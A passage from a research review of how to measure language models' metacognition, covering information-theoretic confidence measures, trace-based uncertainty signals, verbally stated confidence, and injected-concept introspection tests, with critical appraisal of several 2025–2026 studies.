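*Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* defines meta-d′ as the d′ that would produce the observed Type-2 curve if confidence contained no noise of its own. A person who is right 84% of the time but has an AUROC of only 0.66 has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of about 1, so their confidence is only as good as an ideal observer's would be on a harder task. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′, here about 0.5.

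### Normalised metacognitive information

Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposed measuring the mutual information between confidence and correctness instead:

I(correct; confidence) = H(correct) − H(correct | confidence)

H(correct) is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before you see the confidence score, and H(correct | confidence) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. One of Dayan's two normalised versions divides the information by the initial uncertainty:

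I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

The ratio is 0 if confidence gives no information about correctness and 1 if it determines correctness completely. For example, a model might get 70 of 100 questions right, including 54 of the 60 on which it has high confidence and 16 of the 40 on which it has low confidence. H(correct) is then 0.88 bits. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits for a high-confidence answer and 0.97 bits for a low-confidence one, so the weighted average is 0.67 bits. Confidence therefore provides 0.21 bits of information about correctness, and the ratio is 0.24.

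This measure doesn't require bell curves or a choice between two alternatives. But the experimenter has to sort confidence into bands, and a small sample inflates the estimate of information. The measure also ignores the order of the bands, so a model that was right more often when it was *less* confident could get the same ratio as a model with the opposite pattern.

A ratio well below 1 doesn't necessarily indicate poor metacognition. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* shows that, under its assumptions, a classifier that makes any mistakes can't reach 1. The intuition for two options is that a classifier that knew its answer was wrong would switch to the other one. This limit may not apply to typed answers, since a model could know that its answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

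None of these measures fully separates metacognition from task performance. Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* and found that all of them were valid, but many depended strongly on how well people did the task.

### Cacioli's study of four open models

Cacioli used these methods to measure how much token probabilities reveal about correctness. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 5,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 factual questions from Natural Questions. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures between 0.1 and 2, giving 224,000 answers. Cacioli used the length-normalised log probability of each answer as its confidence score and sorted the scores into eight bands. To correct for the upward bias in mutual information, Cacioli shuffled the scores 2,000 times and subtracted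 the information that the shuffled scores seemed to carry.

The table gives the results at temperature 1, from the version of July 2026. The last two columns are normalised metacognitive information.

| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Ratio, TriviaQA | Ratio, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Base | 47.8% | 0.847 | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 56.0% | 0.792 | 0.206 | 0.085 |
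| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 58.4% | 0.833 | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 62.7% | 0.760 | 0.151 | 0.108 |

The scores behind these AUROCs removed only 15% to 30% of the uncertainty about correctness on TriviaQA, and 9% to 16% on Natural Questions. AUROC and the share of uncertainty removed ranked the models identically on both datasets.

An earlier version of the study used the M-ratio, which Cacioli has since abandoned. A model that types an answer isn't choosing between two alternatives, so there is no d′ to divide by. An experimenter can still calculate a ratio by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives, but d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence and correctness. The ratio is then close to 1 whether or not the model's confidence is informative.

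The small differences that remained between M-ratios mostly reflected the shape of the ROC curve, which depends on how widely confidence varies among wrong answers compared with right ones. The ratio of the two spreads ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 1.18 for Llama 3 Base, and the models ranked in the same order on Natural Questions. Two models with the same AUROC can have differently shaped curves, so one may be better at picking out a few very reliable answers and the other at rejecting the worst.

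The information ratio also varied by subject. For every model, it was lowest on science and technology questions, between 0.08 and 0.26, compared with 0.28 to 0.35 on popular culture and entertainment questions. A test of introspection that uses only science questions may therefore have a weaker signal to detect.

Temperature had little effect on the ratio for three of the models. The ratio varied by less than 0.03 between temperatures of 0.3 and 1, although accuracy fell. The exception was Llama 3 Base, whose ratio varied by 0.10.

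Cacioli also calculated how much accuracy would improve if each model answered only the half of the questions on which it was most confident. Llama 3 Base gained most, rising from 47.8% to 74.0%, and Gemma gained least, rising from 62.7% to 80.1%. The four models rank in the same order by this gain as by the information ratio. This is weaker support for the ratio than it seems, because both measures are calculated from the same confidence scores and the same marks.

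### A marking program that missed correct answers

The first two versions of the study reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was, with a rank correlation of −1.00 between accuracy and the information ratio. This result turned out to depend largely on the program that marked the answers.

The program accepted an answer if its text was identical or very similar to a listed correct answer. It often rejected a correct name inside a longer sentence, and some models wrote longer sentences than others. Cacioli compared the program's marks with 1,200 human judgements and found that it had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. The corrected program also accepts any answer that contains a listed answer as an unbroken sequence of words. This raised agreement with the human judgements from 0.76 to 0.86, with few answers wrongly accepted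 (1.4%).

Mistral's accuracy rose by 13.3 percentage points, and its information ratio fell from 0.328, the highest of the four, to 0.206, the third highest. The correlation between accuracy and the ratio weakened to −0.80 on TriviaQA and disappeared on Natural Questions. With only four models, even −0.80 is weak evidence, since random orderings would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, a third of the time. Cacioli no longer claims that more accurate models have lower ratios.

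Several findings still held after the correction, including the ranking of the models by the shape of their ROC curves, the low ratios for science and the small effect of temperature on three models.

Mistakes in marking that are unrelated to confidence normally make confidence look less informative than it is. Mistral's AUROC was instead too high before the marking was corrected, and fell from 0.855 to 0.792 afterwards. The wording of an answer probably affected both its mark and its confidence score, since length-normalised probability also depends on wording, so the two could agree for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

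The corrected marks still contain errors. In a further check of 630 answers across seven models, 18.4% of those the new program rejected were correct, and this rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4. The exact order of the models therefore remains uncertain. Marking typed answers avoids having to group every answer a model might give, but the experimenter still has to decide which wordings match the reference answer.

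### When there are too few wrong answers

Cacioli's models answered about half the TriviaQA questions correctly, which is ideal for this kind of test. The entropy of correctness, H(correct), was between 0.95 and its maximum of 1 bit. When a model is nearly always right, its correctness varies much less, so there is much less to predict.

GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 questions. A model that got 96% of them right would make about eight mistakes, and H(correct) would be 0.24 bits. Each mistake would determine an eighth of the AUROC, so moving one wrong answer from the lowest confidence to the highest would lower the AUROC by 0.125. If confidence followed bell curves and the true AUROC were 0.75, 95% of such tests would give a result between about 0.58 and 0.92. With 99 right and 99 wrong answers, the range would be roughly 0.68 to 0.82.

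The information ratio would be no more reliable. With eight confidence bands and 198 questions, uninformative scores would appear to carry about 0.03 bits, which is negligible relative to 1 bit but more than a tenth of 0.24 bits. Subtracting the average information measured for shuffled scores removes this bias but not the random variation.

A few marking errors would also matter much more. If a marking program wrongly rejected 1% of the 190 right answers, it would add about two false mistakes to the eight real ones.

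The correlation between correctness and delegation cannot be high under these conditions. If the model delegated 40 of the 198 questions, including all eight that it would get wrong, the correlation would be only 0.41.

Simple agreement between confidence and correctness has the opposite problem, because high accuracy inflates it. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in a separate prompt, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash said yes when its answer was right or no when it was wrong 90.7% of the time, the best of three proprietary models. But it answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored higher by always saying yes. The paper's figures imply that it said yes to about 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong.

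To remove the effect of a constant bias towards yes, Park and colleagues converted each of these two rates to a position on a bell curve and subtracted one from the other. They call the result Type-2 d′. Unlike meta-d′, it doesn't require a Type-1 choice between two alternatives. Gemini scored 0.68 on this measure, the lowest of the three, but its score still depends on the small share of questions it got wrong.

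The obvious remedy is to ask harder questions, if the experimenter can mark them reliably. The experimenter could also start with a larger pool. At an error rate of 4%, the model would get about 100 of 2,500 questions wrong. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of right answers, so the experimenter could run the resource-intensive part of the study on those 100 questions and a random 100 that the model got right. The AUROC from this balanced set would have a margin of error of about 0.07.

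### Uncertainty along the trace

In thinking mode, the probability of the final answer mostly reflects the conclusion already reached in the trace. The trace may be more informative, because a model can be uncertain at many points in it and still finish with a near-certain answer. Several recent studies have used signals from the trace to predict whether the answer is right.

Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, treat uncertainty as a curve that runs along the trace. At every token, they calculate three quantities:

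- the entropy of the next token;
- p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the token the model chose;
- an estimate of how much that probability would change if the model's parameters were slightly different.

They then repeat the calculations for the eventual final answer instead of the next token, which gives six curves per trace. They reduce each curve to five numbers: its averages early, midway and late in the trace, its slope, and how closely it follows a straight line. They train a simple classifier on these 30 numbers to predict whether the answer is right.

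They tested five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on school math problems (GSM8K) and logic questions (ProntoQA). The table compares the AUROC of the uncertainty profile with that of Self-Certainty, an existing measure of how concentrated the next-token probabilities are on average.

| Model | GSM8K, profile | GSM8K, Self-Certainty | ProntoQA, profile | ProntoQA, Self-Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
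| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 1.5B | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

Uncertainty tended to fall more steeply and less evenly before right answers. The gains were large for some models, but the last two in the table, trained specifically to reason, gained only 0.08 and nothing on GSM8K. Two models were close to chance on ProntoQA. The comparison also favours the profile, because its classifier learned from examples marked right or wrong and Self-Certainty did not.

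The profile could predict correctness from the first 300 tokens, with an AUROC of up to 0.801 on GSM8K. Those tokens may be much of the trace if the model writes short solutions. The early signal may also reflect how hard the question is, which anyone might be able to guess.

### Counting the tokens on which models disagree

In *Probability Is Not Enough*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from an earlier method that multiplies the probabilities of the tokens most relevant to the answer. When they replaced all those probabilities with the same constant, so that only the number of tokens mattered, calibration generally improved, so they looked for a better set of tokens to count.

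The method has a second model read the trace and compares its next-token probabilities with those of the model that wrote the trace. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the average of the two distributions minus the average of their entropies. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 1 − 0.47, or 0.53 bits. A token counts as divergent if this value exceeds a threshold, which was 0.50 for the Qwen2.5 models. Confidence starts at 95% and falls by nine percentage points for each divergent token, to a minimum of 5%.

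Li and colleagues tested eight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on four sets of mathematics problems. The count had an average calibration error of 13.0%, compared with 32.7% to 42.4% for three measures based on token probabilities over the whole trace. It improved ranking much less, with an AUROC of 0.753 against 0.727 to 0.738 for the probability measures, although combining it with the average token probability raised the AUROC to 0.808. Most of the benefit is therefore in calibration, which matters less than ranking for a test of introspection.

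The method also works when the probabilities from the model that wrote the trace aren't available. Two other models read the trace, and the program counts the tokens on which those two disagree. In these tests, the count often ranked answers less well than the confidence the original model stated in words.

### Asking for the answer again

In *TrAC*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) take a completed trace, add the words "The final answer is" and have the model answer again in at most 16 tokens. They record whether the new answer matches the original and how probable the new tokens were. A classifier trained on answers marked right or wrong turns these measurements into a score.

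The team tested six reasoning models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics problems. The second answer matched the first after 87.6% of correct traces but only 24.7% of incorrect ones. The table gives the average AUROC of several scores.

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average log probability of the trace | 0.672 |
| Trained score from token uncertainty along the trace | 0.789 |
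| Trained score from the second answer | 0.834 |
| Trained score from both | 0.894 |
| Agreement among eight sampled answers | 0.878 |

Training alone accounts for some of the gain over average log probability, as the second row shows. The second answer provides further information and adds only about 2% to the time needed to generate the trace, so the combined score slightly outperformed eight full traces in a fraction of the time.

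The score based on the second answer also helped separate right answers from wrong ones when all eight sampled answers agreed, which agreement alone can't do. This happened in 7,485 cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 243 of them. The score's average AUROC on these cases was 0.839. That average is less precise than you would expect from thousands of cases, because the 243 mistakes were spread over 30 combinations of model and question set, or about eight for each.

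The same shortage may explain an odd result for Qwen3-14B on GSM8K. The model got 96.5% of 800 problems right, leaving 28 mistakes, and the second-answer score had an AUROC of 0.490, no better than chance.

Part of the signal comes from the question rather than the trace. When Yu and colleagues asked for an answer without any trace, the score had an AUROC of 0.734, and with a trace from a different problem it had 0.681. These controls still support the claim that the right trace adds something.

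Results were weaker outside mathematics. Three of the models each got 83 to 97 of the GPQA Diamond questions wrong, which gave plenty of errors to test the scores on. The second-answer score had AUROCs of 0.589, 0.648 and 0.768, which were 0.02 to 0.08 higher than those for average log probability. Agreement among eight answers did better for all three models, with AUROCs of 0.745 to 0.796. For questions like those in the Delegate Game, sampling several traces may still be worth the extra compute.

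An experimenter could train such a score on difficult problems, where mistakes are common, and apply it to easier ones. Yu and colleagues found that the combined score kept its average AUROC, at 0.897, on a set of mathematics problems left out of its training, but scores trained on mathematics did not transfer well to other subjects.

### Information the model may not use

Like the predictors fitted to activations, these scores show that information about correctness is present, but not that the model uses it. In all the studies of traces, a program outside the model calculated the score, often after training on thousands of marked answers. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that such predictive information often does not change what a model does.

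Some of these signals aren't private to the model either. When two other models read a trace and a program counts their disagreements, the count depends only on the text. A model could sensibly use that count to decide when to delegate, but it would have no advantage over an outside reader.

To test whether a model uses the information in its token probabilities, an experimenter has to compare those probabilities with the model's own decisions about which questions to delegate. Suppose a model would get 200 of 400 questions right, and it delegates 140 of the 400, including 100 that it would get wrong. If delegating the 140 answers with the lowest token probabilities would have caught 120 wrong ones, the model's decisions don't reflect all the information in its probabilities. The comparison can't show whether the model lacks access to that information or has access but doesn't use it.

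## Confidence that models state in words after reasoning

An experimenter who can't get token probabilities can ask the model how confident it is. The answer, called verbal confidence, doesn't require a list of possible outcomes, and it can vary after reasoning even when entropy doesn't. A model that has settled on B in its reasoning trace may still write "Confidence: 70%", which provides information that is no longer available from the entropy. Whether this number is evidence of introspection depends on where the model gets it, because anyone else who reads the trace could also use it to estimate confidence.

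### Forcing a model to reason first

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) tested two explanations of verbal confidence. A model might have a hidden estimate of its uncertainty that it can report. Or it might have no usable estimate until it has written out some possible answers, and the number it states might just summarise them.

DeepSeek R1-32B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen-32B that DeepSeek trained to reason, answered 270 open-ended questions about facts and mathematics and gave its confidence as a percentage right after each answer. A program controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a set number of tokens. If the model tried to stop earlier, the program added "Wait," to make it continue.

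For comparison, they calculated semantic entropy from ten answers that the model gave without reasoning. The table shows how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones when the reasoning used about as many tokens as the ten answers.

| Questions | Measure | Tokens per question | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Stated, no reasoning | 15 | 39% | 0.56 |
| All | Stated after reasoning | 223 | 55% | 0.72 |
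| All | Semantic entropy | 218 | 37% | 0.88 |
| Facts | Stated, no reasoning | 16 | 51% | 0.66 |
| Facts | Stated after reasoning | 223 | 53% | 0.84 |
| Facts | Semantic entropy | 177 | 47% | 0.89 |
| Mathematics | Stated, no reasoning | 15 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | Stated after reasoning | 222 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Mathematics | Semantic entropy | 241 | 25% | 0.86 |

Without reasoning, the model was usually overconfident, and its stated confidence was barely better than chance at identifying errors. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, its average confidence stayed at about 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones. This gap distinguishes wrong answers from right ones, although 80% is still far too high for wrong answers. On mathematics, stated confidence needed about 3,500 tokens of reasoning to match semantic entropy.

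The factual questions are the most informative because reasoning hardly changed how many of them the model got right, yet the AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84. The model had become better at judging its answers. The remaining gap to semantic entropy is small relative to the margin of error, which is about 0.07 for an AUROC of 0.84 on fewer than 150 questions.

After reasoning, the AUROC for all questions together is 0.72, lower than for facts or mathematics alone. This can happen when the same stated confidence corresponds to different accuracy for different kinds of question, for example if the model states higher confidence in its wrong answers to mathematics questions than in its correct answers to factual ones. A test that correlates stated confidence with delegation should therefore control for the kind of question, as Ackerman did with entropy.

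The comparison with semantic entropy is also not exact, because the two measures were applied to different sets of answers. The answers without reasoning included many more mistakes in mathematics, which were probably easier to detect. The model also gave the ten answers without reasoning traces, so their entropy is not the marginal answer entropy in thinking mode. Testing whether stated confidence can substitute for that entropy would require sampling several traces per question and comparing the spread of their conclusions with the confidence stated after each one.

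Podolak and Verma's results support the claim that the model they tested couldn't state a good estimate of its confidence without reasoning, though its AUROC on factual questions was above chance even then. They draw the stronger conclusion that the model has no hidden estimate to report and has to explore possible answers first. But Kossen and colleagues found that other models' activations contain information about confidence before the models write an answer, so a poor stated estimate doesn't show that a model has no hidden one.

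### A reader that sees only the trace

If the confidence DeepSeek states summarises its trace, another reader should be able to work it out from the same text. Podolak and Verma tested this by having a second model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, read the trace, list the possible answers in it, and predict which one DeepSeek would give. They used the entropy of that prediction as the second model's measure of DeepSeek's uncertainty.

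Without the trace, the reader's uncertainty had little relation to DeepSeek's stated confidence. With traces of about 3,400 tokens, the absolute rank correlation between the two was 0.57. The reader also detected DeepSeek's errors almost as well as DeepSeek did, with an AUROC of 0.841 against 0.851.

Privileged access should give a model an advantage over an outsider, but here the advantage was only 0.01. The model could have produced the confidence it stated after reasoning by rereading its own text, which is a serious problem for treating that confidence as introspection.

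However, a correlation of 0.57 is too low to show that the two scores contain the same information. If each score correlated at 0.5 with whether the answer is right, the partial correlation between DeepSeek's confidence and correctness, controlling for the reader's score, would be about 0.30. DeepSeek's confidence could therefore contain considerable information that the reader missed. Some of it might be private, but some might be in the trace, where a better reader would have found it.

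*Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) estimates the value of stated confidence more directly, by measuring how much the AUROC improves when stated confidence is added to a score calculated from the model's reasoning. The gain was 0.112 for Claude on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of difficult multiple-choice questions, but only 0.006 for Claude on GPQA. It was 0.002 for Gemini on medical questions, although Gemini's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.751 by itself. Claude's ratings of the same question also varied much more on GPQA (average standard deviation 0.127) than on MMLU-Pro (0.021).

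The reader experiment is less conclusive because DeepSeek was instructed to "constantly reevaluate your confidence" in its trace. In one example, it worked out which town has the Fitzwilliam Museum and wrote that its confidence was high before stating 95%. A reader of that trace can use the written statement of confidence and doesn't need to infer anything from the alternatives DeepSeek considered.

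The other problem is that the reader was prompted to list the answers in the trace *plus the correct answer* as its options. If the reader knew or could work out the correct answer, the list would tend to be longer when DeepSeek was wrong, because it would include at least two real candidates, whereas there might be only one when DeepSeek was right. The reader's entropy could then depend on correctness for a reason unrelated to the trace, which would make the reader look better than it was.

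The reader experiment suggests that the model doesn't need private access when it states the final number. But no reader can establish whether the model used private information earlier, when it wrote the doubts down. Something inside the model made the words "I'm not exactly sure" likely, and that may have been an internal confidence signal.

A better experiment would omit the instruction to discuss confidence and restrict the options to answers that appear in the trace. To find out where the doubts come from, the experimenter could have another model reason about the same questions. If doubts in DeepSeek's traces predicted DeepSeek's errors better than the other model's doubts did, surface cues alone would be an unlikely explanation.

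### More reasoning and confidence in wrong answers

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied four reasoning models that are now several generations old: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The models typically stated confidence above 85%, even when they were wrong. Their calibration was especially poor on SimpleQA because none of them got more than 40% of the questions right.

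Calibration error fell as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.69 for Claude and nearly −1 for Gemini. A model that states nearly the same confidence every time would produce this pattern. If it always states 90%, its calibration error is 5 points on a set where it gets 85% right and 55 points on a set where it gets 35% right. The error therefore reflects the difficulty of the questions as much as the model's self-knowledge.

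The team then ran Claude and o3-mini with low, medium and high amounts of reasoning. On average, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% and calibration error fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly, but calibration error rose by much more.

The clearest evidence of growing overconfidence comes from the questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so calibration error equals the average stated confidence. It rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude between the low and high levels.

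Mei and colleagues measured calibration, not how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, so their results don't show whether reasoning made the models' confidence less informative. If o3-mini's confidence rose by 7 points on every question, the ranking would stay the same, and if it rose more on right answers than on wrong ones, the ranking would improve.

Mei and colleagues also gave each trace to a new session of the same model and asked it to rate the answer again. When they told it to look for flaws, calibration generally improved for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini but got worse for Claude, which became more confident. They call this introspection, but the new session has only the text, not the earlier session's activations, so in the terms used here it is another outside reader. Better calibration isn't strong evidence of insight here either, because any instruction that makes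 an overconfident model less confident will tend to improve its calibration.

### The argument that reasoning locks in an answer

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, offer a theory of why confidence should rise. In their commitment model, the model settles on an initial answer h₀ and then writes a trace that depends on it. C_t is the share of the first t tokens that support h₀:

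C_t = (1/t) × (number of the first t tokens that support h₀)

They assume that stated confidence never falls when this share rises. The initial answer doesn't change, so its chance of being right stays the same. If the share grows with the length of the trace, the model becomes more confident without becoming more accurate.

If each token has an 80% chance of supporting h₀, the expected share of supporting tokens is 80% after ten tokens or a thousand, so the argument predicts no increase in confidence. To get an increase, Hiremath and Hiremath assume that this chance never falls as the trace gets longer. It must also rise at some point, which means that support for an answer must make further support more likely.

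This assumption fails when a trace backtracks. Suppose 80 of the first 100 tokens support B, but the model then finds a mistake and only 30 of the next 100 do. The share falls from 80% to 55%, so the theory predicts that confidence in B will fall. If the model switches to C, its chance of being right also changes, and the share of tokens supporting B has little to do with how confident it should be in its final answer.

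Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models revise their answers partway through reasoning. Their theory may better describe the end of a trace, after the answer has settled. In the experiments of Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues, answers settled at very different points in different traces, even from the same model on the same set of questions. Adding "Wait," encouraged DeepSeek to reconsider, and its average confidence in wrong answers fell. However, the set of questions it got wrong changed with reasoning length, since it got more of them right as it reasoned for longer.

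Hiremath and Hiremath's own data also fit the theory poorly. They gave 47 questions designed to tempt the model into a wrong answer to Llama 3.1 8B, with prompts asking for four different amounts of reasoning. The average confidence is the accuracy plus the gap they report.

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points |
| Light | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points |
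| Medium | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points |

Confidence rose by only 3 points, and it had almost no room to rise further, while accuracy rose by nearly 28 points, so heavy reasoning halved the overconfidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from light to medium reasoning, but with only 40 to 50 usable responses at each level, this could easily be chance.

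The paper's claim that calibration got worse before it got better is based on a different set of figures, calibration errors of 0.044, 0.104, 0.050 and 0.015. These can't be right if they describe the same responses as the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, which was never below 0.245. Calibration error averages the size of that gap in each confidence band, so it can't be smaller than the overall gap.

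Only 42% of the responses contained an answer and a confidence level that the program could read, and a model that is unsure may be less likely to reply in the required format. The larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, was tested only without reasoning. The paper usefully describes how drift might occur, but it provides very little evidence that drift occurs.

### Better ranking with a higher average

Reasoning can make stated confidence more useful and more exaggerated at the same time. Suppose a model gives two right answers and two wrong ones:

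| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Average | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little reasoning | 80%, 70% | 80%, 70% | 75% | 0.5 |
| More reasoning | 98%, 95% | 90%, 85% | 92% | 1 |

The model's confidence in its wrong answers has risen by 12.5 points and it is much more overconfident overall, but its confidence now separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Reasoning would therefore appear harmful in a study of calibration and helpful in a study of discrimination.

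This difference explains how both sets of results could be right, but it isn't the only one. Podolak and Verma mainly compared reasoning with no reasoning, whereas Mei and colleagues compared a little reasoning with a lot. Early in a trace, the model might generate alternatives that lower its confidence in wrong answers, and later it might generate arguments for whichever answer is left. An experimenter could test this by giving a model the same questions with amounts of reasoning ranging from none to a great deal, and reporting the AUROC as well as the average confidence in right and wrong answers.

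For a test of introspection, the ranking of answers by stated confidence matters more than the level of confidence. Raising every stated confidence by the same amount doesn't affect its correlation with delegation, unless so many answers reach 100% that they can no longer be told apart.

### A few round numbers

Stated confidence also varies little. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68.4% of questions, GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and two Llama 4 models most often gave 90.

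The entropy of each model's confidence ratings across questions was between 0.95 and 1.88 bits, compared with 6.66 bits if a model had used all 101 values equally. This measures the spread of a model's ratings over many questions, not the entropy of its answer to one question. The prompts didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, so the study doesn't show whether reasoning first would spread the ratings out.

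Stated confidence can still be informative when a model uses only a few values. Suppose a model states only 95% or 100%, and it states 100% for 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The AUROC is then 0.75, with ties counted as half. Dai and Wang report AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.88 for the six models.

But some of those values look doubtful. Gemini was right on 79% of the questions where it stated a confidence of 100, and on 78% of all questions, so an answer it rated 100 was hardly more likely to be right than its average answer. If these figures came from a single set of questions, the AUROC couldn't be above about 0.6, but the paper gives 0.79. The figures are averages over three sets, which might account for the mismatch.

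The round numbers seem to be partly a habit of writing. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, nine-tenths of each model's ratings fell within a range of only about 3 points. On irregular scales such as 0 to 73, between 68% and 83% of the ratings were still multiples of five. A difference between 90% and 95% may therefore reflect which numbers are common in the training data more than it reflects the model's uncertainty.

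Dai and Wang recommend a confidence scale from 0 to 20, which gave every model a higher M-ratio than the usual scale. For GPT-5.2, it rose from 0.92 to 0.95. But they calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from the same confidence ratings and marks, the practice that led Cacioli to abandon the M-ratio, so the higher M-ratios are weak support for the new scale.

Another option is to use the probabilities of all the percentages the model could have written. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reads the probability of every percentage from 0 to 100. Weighting each percentage by its probability and averaging would distinguish a model that narrowly chose 95% over 70% from one that gave 70% almost no probability. But this requires token probabilities, which verbal confidence was supposed to make unnecessary, and it won't help if the probabilities of the percentages are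 concentrated too.

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) put a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, in 27% when it could abstain, and in 80% when it had to give a number. When giving a number, it put most of the probability on the highest rating. An experimenter who asked only for numbers would have concluded that the model could hardly recognise uncertainty, although its answers in words showed that it usually could.

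### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately. The ordinary reward for a right answer doesn't do this, because it is the same whatever confidence the model states. One solution is to subtract from the reward a penalty of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On average, this penalty is lowest when the model states its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.6 and 0.36 for stating 0.95.

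Hiremath and Hiremath suggest penalising high confidence in wrong answers, but if that were the only term involving confidence, the model would do best by always stating 0% confidence. Even the squared penalty can mostly train a model to state its average accuracy on every question, which gives good calibration but doesn't help in choosing which questions to delegate.

A different approach uses the model's consistency as the target. The experimenter samples several answers to each training question, finds the share that agree, and trains the model to state that share. If seven answers in ten match, the model should write 70%. In thinking mode, this would teach the model to report its consistency after one reasoning trace, when measuring it would otherwise take ten. It would also teach the model to state high confidence in wrong answers that it gives consistently.

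*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) tried this with Gemma 3 4B. The paper reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, so small models have plenty of room to improve. The preregistered experiment produced a negative result, and the method worked only in a later, unplanned version. That success is provisional until someone replicates it, because researchers who try enough variations will eventually find one that works by chance.

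Training a model to state its confidence is similar to fitting a predictor to its activations, except that the predictor becomes part of the model and its output is a sentence. Success would show that the model contained the information and that training could connect it to what the model writes. It wouldn't show that the model could report its confidence before the training.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes a 2026 study by Miao and Ungar, who found that a model's activations represent both its chance of being right and the confidence it will state, but in unrelated directions. Such a model has a relevant signal that its stated confidence doesn't reflect, so there may well be a connection to make between the two.

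But a model could learn from training, without using that signal, that its answers tend to disagree more about obscure dates than about capital cities, and state its confidence accordingly. Its confidence estimates would be well calibrated and would rank its answers fairly well, but would depend only on surface cues. Improved estimates after training are therefore weaker evidence of introspection than equally good estimates from a model that had never seen feedback on its own accuracy or consistency.

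To test for privileged access, the experimenter can train a second model on the same questions and target numbers. If the second model predicts the first model's accuracy just as well, the first model has no privileged access that the test can detect. If the first model does better, particularly on subjects that were not in the training data, it is probably using information that the question doesn't supply. The experimenter can also check whether the first model gets better at choosing which questions to delegate, a task in which it doesn't state a number. If only its stated confidence improves, it may have learned only what to write when asked for a percentage.

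## Tests that change the internal state or remove outside cues

A test that correlates decisions with entropy depends on the model's uncertainty varying from question to question. An experimenter with access to the model's activations can instead alter them on randomly chosen trials and ask the model whether anything changed. If half the trials are altered, a 0-or-1 variable marking the altered trials has a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest possible for such a variable, even if every answer the model gives is nearly certain. The experimenter also knows which trials were altered, so they don't need a proxy such as entropy.

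But these experiments test whether a model can notice a foreign pattern in its activations, which is a different ability from sensing how likely an answer is to be right. A model could have either ability without the other.

### Injected concepts

Lindsey developed the best-known test of this kind in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To represent a word as a vector v, he recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about" followed by that word, and subtracted the average for other words. He then added αv to the model's activations at one layer, where α sets the strength. In the prompt, he told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

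With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, and it reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. To succeed, it had to name the right concept and report the injection before mentioning the concept, because after that it could infer the injection from its own text. If half the trials contained an injection, a hit rate of 20% with no false alarms would give a correlation of 0.33 between injections and reports, which a test could easily detect despite the low hit rate.

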